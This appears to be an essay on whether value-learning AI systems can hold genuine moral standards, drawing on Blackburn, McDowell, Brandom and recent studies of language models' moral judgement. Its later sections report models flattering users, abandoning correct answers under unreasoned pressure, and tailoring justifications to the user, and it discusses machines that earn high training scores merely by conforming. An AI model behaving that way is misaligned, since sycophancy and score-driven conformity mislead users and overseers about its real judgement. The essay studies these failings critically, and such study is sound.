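If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, it is 95%. The program adjusts the scores until the probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible, and the developers train the language model to give answers with high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons reveal only differences between scores, and only for the range of answers that people have compared. The formula also leaves out people's reasons. One person may choose an answer because it is honest and another because it flatters him, and both choices raise its score.

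Developers can state some of what comparisons leave out. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the developers train it on the improved versions. A model also uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace some of the human judgements. OpenAI's Model Spec also describes in ordinary language how the company wants its models to behave.

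Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a principle such as "be helpful" does not settle what counts as help. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model might supply them, refuse so that she learns something, or explain the ideas and let her work out the answers. If the developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions. This is a fair criticism of short principles, but people also have to interpret "be kind". We still need to know what guides the model's interpretation.

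### One policy and three explanations

The methods described so far assume that people's choices are a fairly good guide to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could infer without this assumption. They modelled a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy (what the person would do in every situation) and contains all of the person's biases. They also gave the machine this policy in advance.

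Let R be a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Carol would do and 0 to everything else. Then at least three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | Why Carol helps Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | R | She wants to help. |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −R | She wants not to help, and always does the opposite of what she wants. |
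| Indifferent: does the same whatever the rewards are | 0 | She wants nothing, and just helps. |

Carol never makes a mistake under the first explanation, and every action she takes is a mistake under the second. Both explanations predict all her actions, so observing her further cannot help the machine choose between them.

The second explanation cannot be dismissed as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds very little to a program, so any sensible explanation of Carol has a reversed version that is about as simple. The three explanations in the table are simpler still, because they need only a description of what she does and a few extra instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not claim to have proved, that a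 sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how one action can fit opposite aims. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. If she is going by the odds, she expects to win and wants the money, but if she is going by Bob's manner, she expects to lose and wants to flatter him. We could probably tell which by watching her play when she knew his cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this would rely on many assumptions about how people think.

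They called these *normative assumptions*, and inferred that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. This fits McDowell's account of how reasons explain actions.

In physics, it makes no practical difference which of two theories we use if they always make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later forum post, contrasts this with preferences. A machine built to satisfy Carol would drive her to Ann's field if it accepted the first explanation, but might lock her in the house if it accepted the second.

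Armstrong and Mindermann described their result as an instance of Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is", which is only partly right. The machine needs a standard of rationality to work out what Carol wants, but what she wants is still a fact about her. Whether she ought to want it is a separate question. A machine that made perfect inferences about the boy whose uncles took him to dogfights would learn to value dogfights.

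Later research still needs assumptions. Skalse and Abate start with a model of how people turn rewards into actions, and the 2026 results that recover more than a person's favourite action also depend on such a model. This work has made it clearer how much each assumption allows a machine to learn and how badly a small error in one can mislead it.

### Which parts of the system can be right or good

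Suppose that engineers have given a machine a reward function that is supposed to represent morality. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, asked which moral words would then apply to which parts of the system. Their answers are roughly these:

| Part of the system | Right or wrong? | Good or bad? | Fitting or unfitting? | A reason for or against? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
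| An action in a situation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward | No | Yes | No | Yes |

An action is good, at least taken by itself, if its reward is positive, and it is right if it belongs to a policy that collects the most moral reward. Reward cannot be the same thing as rightness, because rewards come in degrees and rightness does not. A reward might be a reason for an action, but Knoks and Slavkovik see two difficulties. An action usually has several reasons for and against it but only one reward. Reasons also differ in kind, so we cannot always add them like numbers.

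A design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues uses a separate reward function for each value and ranks the functions in a fixed order. This allows for different kinds of reason. But while it is right to break a dinner promise to save a drowning child, in another case it might be right to keep a promise at some cost to a child's welfare. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a fixed order cannot represent both judgements.

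Their account of fittingness also has a problem. They say that giving money to Doctors Without Borders is a fitting response if the person gives because people are dying, but not if the person gives because most doctors have brown eyes. Yet they count a learning system's response as fitting if it belongs to the best policy. A policy specifies what to do, not why, so both donations would be fitting by this test.

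### Cake or Death

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their scheme to "Cake or Death", an example that David Abel and colleagues published in 2016. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. If it is in the *cake* state, baking earns a reward of 1. If it is in the *death* state, killing earns a reward of 3. The agent can also ask a companion which act is ethical. Suppose that the two states are equally likely, that the wrong act earns 0 and that asking costs nothing. The agent can then expect the following rewards:

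| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Bake at once | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 |
| Kill at once | ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what the companion calls ethical | ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 |

Abel and colleagues concluded that the agent can find the sensible policy of asking. But an agent following it will kill three people if the companion tells it to. In the death state killing earns 3 and baking earns 0, so every policy that maximizes moral reward includes killing in that state, and killing is the right act by the only standard in the system. An agent that could not ask would do better to kill at once than to bake. If p is the probability of the death state, killing has an expected reward of 3p and baking has one of 1 − p, so killing has the higher expected reward whenever p is more than a quarter.

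Abel and colleagues may have meant the death state as a joke, or as a possibility that the agent has not yet ruled out. People sometimes wonder whether something they think wrong is really right. But if a companion told Carol that it was ethical to kill three people instead of baking them a cake, she would conclude that something was wrong with the companion. She can check the answer against her many other moral beliefs, as Neurath's sailors can stand on other planks, but this agent has no other moral beliefs to check it against.

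### Storing values with their reasons

Edelman and colleagues propose giving machines more information than people's preferences, because a preference for A over B does not show whether it comes from conviction, addiction or social pressure. In a *thick model of value*, a machine would also represent what justifies a value, for example that someone cares about honesty because it makes trust possible. The name comes partly from the philosophical term "thick concepts".

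The most developed example is a study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who used a language model to interview people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with an instruction, such as telling her not to have one because of what the Bible says. When the interviewer asked them to reflect, they mentioned what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer, such as whether she could talk to a trusted mentor with more life experience. The researchers recorded these patterns of attention as the participants' values. McDowell had similarly described kindness as noticing which fact matters.

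The participants also judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not chosen.

People may think a process is fair even if it hasn't found the wisest values. Participants also have to judge what is "wiser" by standards they already hold, as they did with "improvement" in Blackburn's account of truth. The boy's uncles could produce a graph on which he grows wiser as he stops pitying the losing dog. Edelman and colleagues suggest some limits, such as requiring a better value to correct an error or omission in the old one, but the uncles would say that pity was the error. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

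A machine might record good reasons without being influenced by them. Suppose the farm machine stores the sentence "Help Ann, because she relied on a promise." It might help her for that reason, or it might help because helping earned high scores in training and still produce the sentence when someone asks for an explanation.

A breeder who keeps only the most fragrant roses makes them meet a standard that the roses themselves never apply. Developers likewise score a machine's answers by a standard and adjust the machine until the scores rise. High scores can show that the machine conforms to the standard in the tested cases, but they cannot by themselves show that it *holds* the standard, because a machine that merely conformed could earn them too. To show that it holds the standard, developers would need evidence that it uses the standard to recognise its own mistakes, including those that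 the scores reward. Even that evidence would leave open whether the standard was the machine's own.

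## Whether a value-learning system could have genuinely normative standards

Blackburn and McDowell wrote about people, and neither explained how to tell whether a machine holds a moral standard or merely conforms to one. But each had a view of what it takes for a person to hold a moral standard, and the two tests below extend those views to machines. The tests are our inferences, and either philosopher might want to change them.

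### A test from Blackburn

On Blackburn's theory, a machine that holds a standard against deception would have to meet three conditions:

1. It has a stable practical attitude. It avoids deceiving people in many kinds of situation, and not only when someone asks it about deception.
2. It has attitudes towards its own sensibility. If it tends to excuse deception when the victim is a stranger, it can be against that tendency.
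3. It can improve its sensibility under criticism, relying on some of its standards while it examines others.

A thermostat meets something like the first condition, since it reliably turns the heating on when a room gets cold. But if somebody sets it to 40 degrees, it has no attitude by which the new setting could count as a mistake.

It is less clear whether the test also requires needs. Blackburn's farmers came to care about promises because they needed one another's help, and a language model does not need help in that way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's moral decisions do not affect its life in the way that people's decisions affect theirs. However, Blackburn used needs to explain how moral attitudes arose, and something can have an attitude without sharing the history that first produced it. If Carol inherited a fortune and never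 needed her neighbours' help again, she might still be ashamed to break a promise.

But needs also help sustain moral attitudes. Carol can put pressure on Dan because he will want help with his own corn one day. If nothing could go well or badly from a machine's point of view, it is hard to see what putting pressure on it would mean. Blackburn's test therefore seems to require that the machine have concerns, though not necessarily needs like ours. It must have goals it works towards, and its attitude to deception must sometimes lead it to give one up.

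### A test from McDowell

McDowell would ask whether the machine responds to reasons *as* reasons. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, which is a reason to leave the house, but not to the smoke as a reason. A person who learns that the smoke comes from burnt toast can understand that it is no longer a reason to leave. She can also ask whether something she has always treated as a reason really is one. McDowell thought people acquire this ability when their elders initiate them into a practice, so we need to know whether training a machine could count as such an initiation.

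The comparison goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. As *Formal Raising* (2026) recounts, he suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of simulating an adult's mind directly. He thought reward and punishment would be only part of the education, and that the teacher might not fully understand what was going on inside the machine.

Much of a child's early upbringing is similar to training. The girl who took her brother's bread gave it back because her parents made her. But they also gave her reasons, which she later used to criticise other people, including adults. Developers who train a model only on scores give it no reasons. Constitutional AI is closer to an upbringing, because the model criticises its own answers using written principles. But if the model raised a good objection to one of those principles, the method wouldn't require anyone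 to consider it.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems' values cannot be their own, because training has already disposed them towards certain views. It replies that this standard is too strict, since people would not meet it either. The American philosopher John Rawls knew that families and societies shape people's values, and still thought that people could form and revise their own idea of a good life. This is a good reply to the claim that trained values can never be a system's own, but it does not show that any particular system can revise its values.

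Engineers can also copy a trained model, which raises a question McDowell did not have to face. The copy has had no upbringing of its own, but it will respond to reasons exactly as well as the original. McDowell could say that the copy inherits the original's history, or that upbringing only explains how human beings come to recognise reasons. He introduced second nature to show that this ability is not supernatural, so he has no obvious need to make upbringing a separate condition.

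### A true statement that misleads

Suppose developers train a language model to condemn deception, and nearly all their examples are lies. A user then describes a new case in which Bob is selling a mare that goes lame every winter. He bought her three days ago, and he tells a buyer, "She has never been lame in all the time I've had her." The model answers that Bob has not deceived anyone, because what he said is true. The user objects that the buyer will think Bob has owned the mare for years. The model then answers that Bob did deceive the buyer, because he chose his words to make the buyer believe something false.

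The model seems to have revised a moral judgement, though a model that agreed with whoever had written last would have given the same answer. We would have to see what the model does next to tell which happened.

| What happens next | Mere adjustment | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The user says, without giving a reason, that Bob's remark was fine after all. | The model changes its answer back. | The model keeps its answer, or asks for a reason. |
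| The user describes an estate agent who crops a motorway out of a photograph, and a conjuror who fools his audience. | The model excuses both because neither says anything false, or condemns both because both mislead. | The model condemns the estate agent but not the conjuror, whose audience came to be fooled. |
| Bob asks the model to write an advertisement for the mare. | The model writes "never lame in my ownership". | The model mentions the lameness, or at least refuses to hide it. |
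| The model has earlier excused a similar trick. | The model lets the earlier answer stand. | The model corrects the earlier answer for the same reason. |

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take a useful account of revision from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. A common-law judge may depart from precedent, but she then has to justify the departure to future judges, who may overrule her. Similarly, a model that revises its view of Bob takes on a commitment about other cases, and its later answers can break that commitment.

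Blackburn could say that the model was already against fooling people and came to disapprove of its own habit of looking only for false sentences. McDowell could say that the model came to recognise a reason it had missed. Both descriptions fit everything in the last column of the table.

Today's language models have a further difficulty, which is that a conversation does not usually change the model itself. If another user describes the mare tomorrow, the model may give its old answer again. If Carol had to be persuaded every morning that misleading people is wrong, we would doubt that she held the standard. The developers could train the model on its conversations, but they would then be the ones deciding which criticisms were good.

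### Lu's three conditions

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when a machine would have an ethics of its own, instead of reflecting the ethics of its designers. Lu proposes that it would need three capacities:

- **Moral reasoning:** it works out which principles it ought to follow, and does not just apply principles that others have given it.
- **Moral intention:** it intends to do what is right because of principles it has worked out.
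- **Moral reflection:** it examines its own moral framework and revises it when it finds inconsistencies.

Lu thinks present systems have none of these capacities. Language models produce moral sentences by predicting the next word, and when they refuse to help with something harmful, they are following constraints others imposed. A military drone may get better at sparing medics in simulated combat, but Lu thinks it is only learning to earn more points.

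The first condition is very demanding if it excludes principles that the machine learned from others. When Carol criticised her neighbours' hatred of outsiders, she relied on a principle those neighbours had taught her. The criticism was hers because of how she used the principle, regardless of where she learned it.

Lu supports the three conditions by comparing two game-playing machines. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people explained its success by its enormous searches and the rules its designers had given it. AlphaGo, which later beat the best human Go players, found moves that professionals then studied and adopted. Lu thinks the best explanation is that AlphaGo had some understanding of Go, and that we should likewise credit a machine with its own ethics when doing so best explains its moral behaviour.

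This standard makes it harder for Lu to dismiss language models on the grounds that they predict words. As Lu notes, AlphaGo just calculates which move is most likely to win. Its successors also learned from wins and losses, much as the drone learned from points. To show that language models lack moral reflection, we need evidence about how they respond to criticism as well as a description of how they work.

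The comparison with Go has its own weakness. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a machine that plays against itself has a fixed standard by which to improve. Nothing comparable settles whether a moral view has improved, and as Blackburn's account of truth showed, we have to use moral standards to decide.

### Whether expressivism fits a machine

Lu also argues that many familiar theories of human morality would not easily apply to machines. Expressivists explain moral judgements by emotions, attitudes or desires, but a machine might reason, intend and reflect without any of these. Even if programmers simulated attitudes, Lu thinks the results would be "tokens in a pipeline rather than genuine mental states". Realists who explain moral judgements by beliefs face a similar problem, since machines may not have beliefs in the human sense. Lu concludes that these theories may need rebuilding,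 but not that machines refute them.

A quasi-realist can reply that a state counts as an attitude because of the role it plays. The shopper's list differs from the detective's in how he uses it, and this would still be true if he kept it on a phone. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, sets out functionalism, the general view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. A human brain, a Martian brain and a computer could then all have the same mental state. On this view, a machine disapproves of deception if it has a state that leads it to avoid deceiving people, object when others deceive, and object to those who don't mind deception. Blackburn described Carol's disapproval in much the same way.

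Lu cannot easily reject this reply, because Lu also defines the three capacities by their roles. Lu argues that a machine could have intentions without human feelings, because an intention is a state that organises plans and guides action. If that is true of intentions, we need a reason to think it is not true of attitudes.

But the reply does not show that any machine plays the whole role. Carol's disapproval includes anger, and she would be ashamed if she did what Bob did. Sekatskaya thinks that the emotional quality of human thoughts and what people treat as salient most likely depend on human neurophysiology. Emotion is an important part of moral judgement for Blackburn, as salience is for McDowell. The imagined society that links "wrong" to shame and contempt suggests that a machine might still share enough of the role, since the society's members make moral judgements without having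 quite our emotions.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas applies expressivism to language models and reaches a less favourable conclusion. He thinks their moral sentences do express attitudes, but that these are a statistical average of the attitudes in the human writing in the models' training data. In his view, the attitudes are not the models' own, because the models have no feelings and cannot commit themselves to anything.

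The human origin of the attitudes does not establish this, since Carol's attitudes came from other people too. The point about averages is more serious, because if half the villagers would forbid Bob to leave the harvest and half would permit it, no average of their views could settle whether he may leave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also lists models' ability to answer from several incompatible moral standpoints as one obstacle to measuring their moral competence. A model that did this without favouring any of the standpoints would fail Blackburn's first condition.

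In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (2016), Frank and Klincewicz ask what engineers would have to assume to build a machine that makes moral judgements. A realist might hope for a "moral microscope" that detects moral facts, though we could check its results only against our own considered judgements. An antirealist could expect a machine to do no more than people do when they make moral judgements, and Frank and Klincewicz compare such a machine to a weather-forecasting model.

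Frank and Klincewicz thought the easiest machine to build would rest on the assumptions that there are no objective moral facts, that moral judgements are beliefs, and that these beliefs need not motivate. The nearest familiar theory is fictionalism, which holds that moral claims are false but worth continuing to make. Lu cites this combination as the least demanding one for people who want to accept a machine's moral advice, but Frank and Klincewicz were discussing what is easiest to build. Someone can take good advice from a machine that is not motivated by it.

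Blackburn's test requires motivation, which the easiest machine to build lacks. A machine that labelled acts "wrong" and did nothing about it would be like the community that classifies acts as wrong out of curiosity. Frank and Klincewicz thought motivation would be far harder to build, partly because an AI on its own could not really act. Developers now build agents that act on people's behalf, so researchers can check whether a system's moral judgements affect what it does. The evidence so far is discouraging. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of research on models' moral competence, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar report that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave accordingly.

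### Whether a machine can stand behind a claim

McDowell and Brandom both took the idea of a space of reasons from Sellars, and Brandom developed it into a theory of assertion. On his theory, someone who asserts something has to answer for it. If Ann says that a pan is made entirely of copper, she commits herself to the claims that it conducts electricity and that it is not made of aluminium, and other people may hold her to them. A two-year-old who walks into a room and says "The house is on fire", but has no idea that he should leave, does not really understand what he has said. A parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red may be a reliable sign that something is red, but it has not asserted that anything is.

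Sparrow and Flenady use this theory to argue that machines cannot assert anything:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything.

On this view, a machine's output gives us reason to believe something only if a person vouches for the machine. If someone challenges that person, answering "The machine said so" is not enough. Sparrow and Flenady point out that McDowell would call this an exculpation, which may excuse her for holding the belief but does not justify it. They would also deny that the model in the example admitted a mistake about Bob, since nobody could hold it responsible for its first answer. Snoswell and colleagues similarly assign any blame for a model's moral failures to its users or developers.

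The argument depends on the second premise, which Sparrow and Flenady think almost everyone accepts. Their own reason for it is that to hold someone responsible, we must be able to distinguish remorse from, say, irritation at being caught. They think we do this through the body, by looking at faces and listening to tones of voice. But we also judge remorse by what people do afterwards. If Bob apologised by letter and never misled a buyer again, Ann could reasonably think he was sorry without having seen his face.

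Sparrow and Flenady also note that ChatGPT could report that a red thing is not green but could not stop at a red light, and they doubt that it had the concept of red. This objection applies to a system that only produces text, but not to a driverless car that could stop at the light and explain why. The car would still have nothing to lose by being wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish it.

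Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also starts from Brandom but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a machine belongs in the space of reasons as long as it can offer reasons and ask others for theirs, and that the complexity of neural networks does not prevent this. Brandom describes this exchange as a game, and the disagreement is partly about what the game includes. Language models already play some of it if it consists of drawing inferences and answering objections, but if players must also bear the consequences of what they say, people currently have to do this for the models.

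A four-year-old gives reasons and asks for them while her parents still answer for much of what she does. People could likewise vouch for a machine and also criticise its reasons. Sparrow and Flenady would object that a machine's outputs have no conceptual content, so there are no reasons to criticise. This objection seems too strong, because it makes understanding a reason depend on being open to blame. McDowell's test is only whether the machine can recognise reasons, and someone might recognise reasons even if nobody was in a position to blame her.

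### How models respond to disagreement

Many experiments have tested the moral answers of language models, but few resemble the example of Bob's mare. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 studies from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored the models' verdicts, 48% also asked for justifications, and 41% tested consistency. Only three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models responded to pressure without reasons. They asked two-choice questions about facts and morals, then told the model that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. Sometimes this pressure pointed to the answer that the benchmark counted as correct, and sometimes to the other. From 972,000 responses under pressure, they calculated how often models corrected wrong answers and how often they abandoned right ones.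 The averages under strong pressure were:

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Right answers abandoned under misleading pressure | 31.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan divided the rate of good changes by the rate of bad ones for each model. The average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. They concluded that models can partly distinguish helpful from misleading pressure about facts, but not about morals. Asking the models to reason first made both good and bad changes more common, and telling them to judge independently made both less common.

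The first row of the table weakens this conclusion. The models did about as well as chance on the moral questions, and even GPT-4o, the strongest on factual questions, scored only 48.6%. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, it has no basis for resisting pressure in one direction more than the other, so we would expect a ratio of about 1. The study shows that models often change moral answers without being given a reason, but not what they would do on moral questions they could already answer well. Several of the models were also old by 2026.

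Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, presented eight models with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm to others. Each model answered on a scale from 1 to 7, then read a short argument for a different position. When that position was one or two points away, the models' average answers moved between 30% and 50% of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way. In 157 trials with distant positions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved to the recommended answer.

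Wang and Koch checked whether the distant arguments were simply worse. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the eight models, rate all 546 arguments for qualities such as clarity and persuasiveness, and found that quality differences explained little of the effect. The pattern also did not appear when they asked factual questions. So the models do more than agree with the last speaker, but how far they move depends heavily on the argument's conclusion. This might be stubbornness or sensible caution about conclusions that seem very wrong.

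Wang and Koch's other experiments are more troubling for the idea that models revise for good reasons. The researchers falsely attributed positions to different sources, and found that a position influenced a model more when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer. They also had models discuss dilemmas with three other copies of themselves. The more capable models tended to resist a majority but give in when all three copies disagreed with them. The psychological experiments that inspired the study had found similar behaviour in people, so these results can't show that models lack standards unless they also show that people do.

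Better reasons seem to have some effect on models' answers, at least outside ethics. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested models on questions with correct answers and found that they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The rebuttals that persuaded them were also better reasoned on average. But in one comparison, a casual, confident rebuttal persuaded models 84.5% of the time, for worse as well as for better.

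Researchers could test this in ethics by varying the relevant facts. *BASIL* (2025) uses the example of Anna, who skips her friend's wedding because it is too far away, and then adds that she supports three children and cannot take any more days off work. This gives a model a reason to judge Anna less harshly, and the researchers can check whether the user's opinion distorts its response to that reason.

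### Consistent answers and good reasons

Blackburn's first condition requires stable attitudes, and developers can train a model to give more stable answers. Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) did this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* by having a language model write moral arguments, judge pairs of them for quality, and learn from its own verdicts. Its judgements of quality resembled those of human raters. After training, the model was more decisive and the order of the options affected its answers less. But it still tended to flatter users, and its answers still changed when someone described the same case differently.

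A person who practised arguing in front of a mirror might likewise become more fluent and confident without judging any better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that developers can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgement. The result also bears on Blackburn's second condition, because this model evaluated its own arguments. But it evaluated them as arguments, which is different from disapproving of its own tendency to flatter people.

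As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. A model that copies the form of moral reasoning may perform well without being competent, so it is difficult to tell good moral judgement from a good imitation of it. They call this difficulty the facsimile problem.

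One response is to test whether a model can find the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored models on whether they identified the relevant features of a case, how they weighed them and whether they noticed missing information, among other things. The models generally did better than people without training in ethics on standard cases, but several did significantly worse than people when irrelevant detail was added. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a related test of whether a model still picks out the same moral features when a case changes in ways that should not matter morally. These studies come close to testing what McDowell called the perception of salience, but a model may name the fact that matters without being guided by it.

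Other research has compared models' reasons with their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses a scale of moral development that runs from concerns such as avoiding punishment up to general principles. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. All the models were also more uniform across dilemmas than people are, which suggests that they had learned a style of justification and applied it everywhere. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that people may rate a model's moral advice as highly as an ethicist's, but that models may depart from their stated principles and adapt their justifications to who the user seems to be.

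Irrelevant influences can also change the verdict itself. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that inducing positive emotions made them rate acts as more acceptable, while negative emotions had the opposite effect. This reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements, though more capable models were less susceptible. Moods affect people's moral judgements too, but if Carol learned that she had condemned Bob only because of a bad mood, she would think she had a reason to reconsider. The reversals alone do not show whether a model could do the same.

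Developers cannot settle the question by announcing which values they have trained, because a published set of principles shows only what a company wants its model to do. Parents may sincerely say that they raised their son to be honest, but to find out whether he is, we would watch how he behaves when he could gain by lying. We would have to watch a model's behaviour too, using cases that were not in its training data, since Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may already have seen the published tests.
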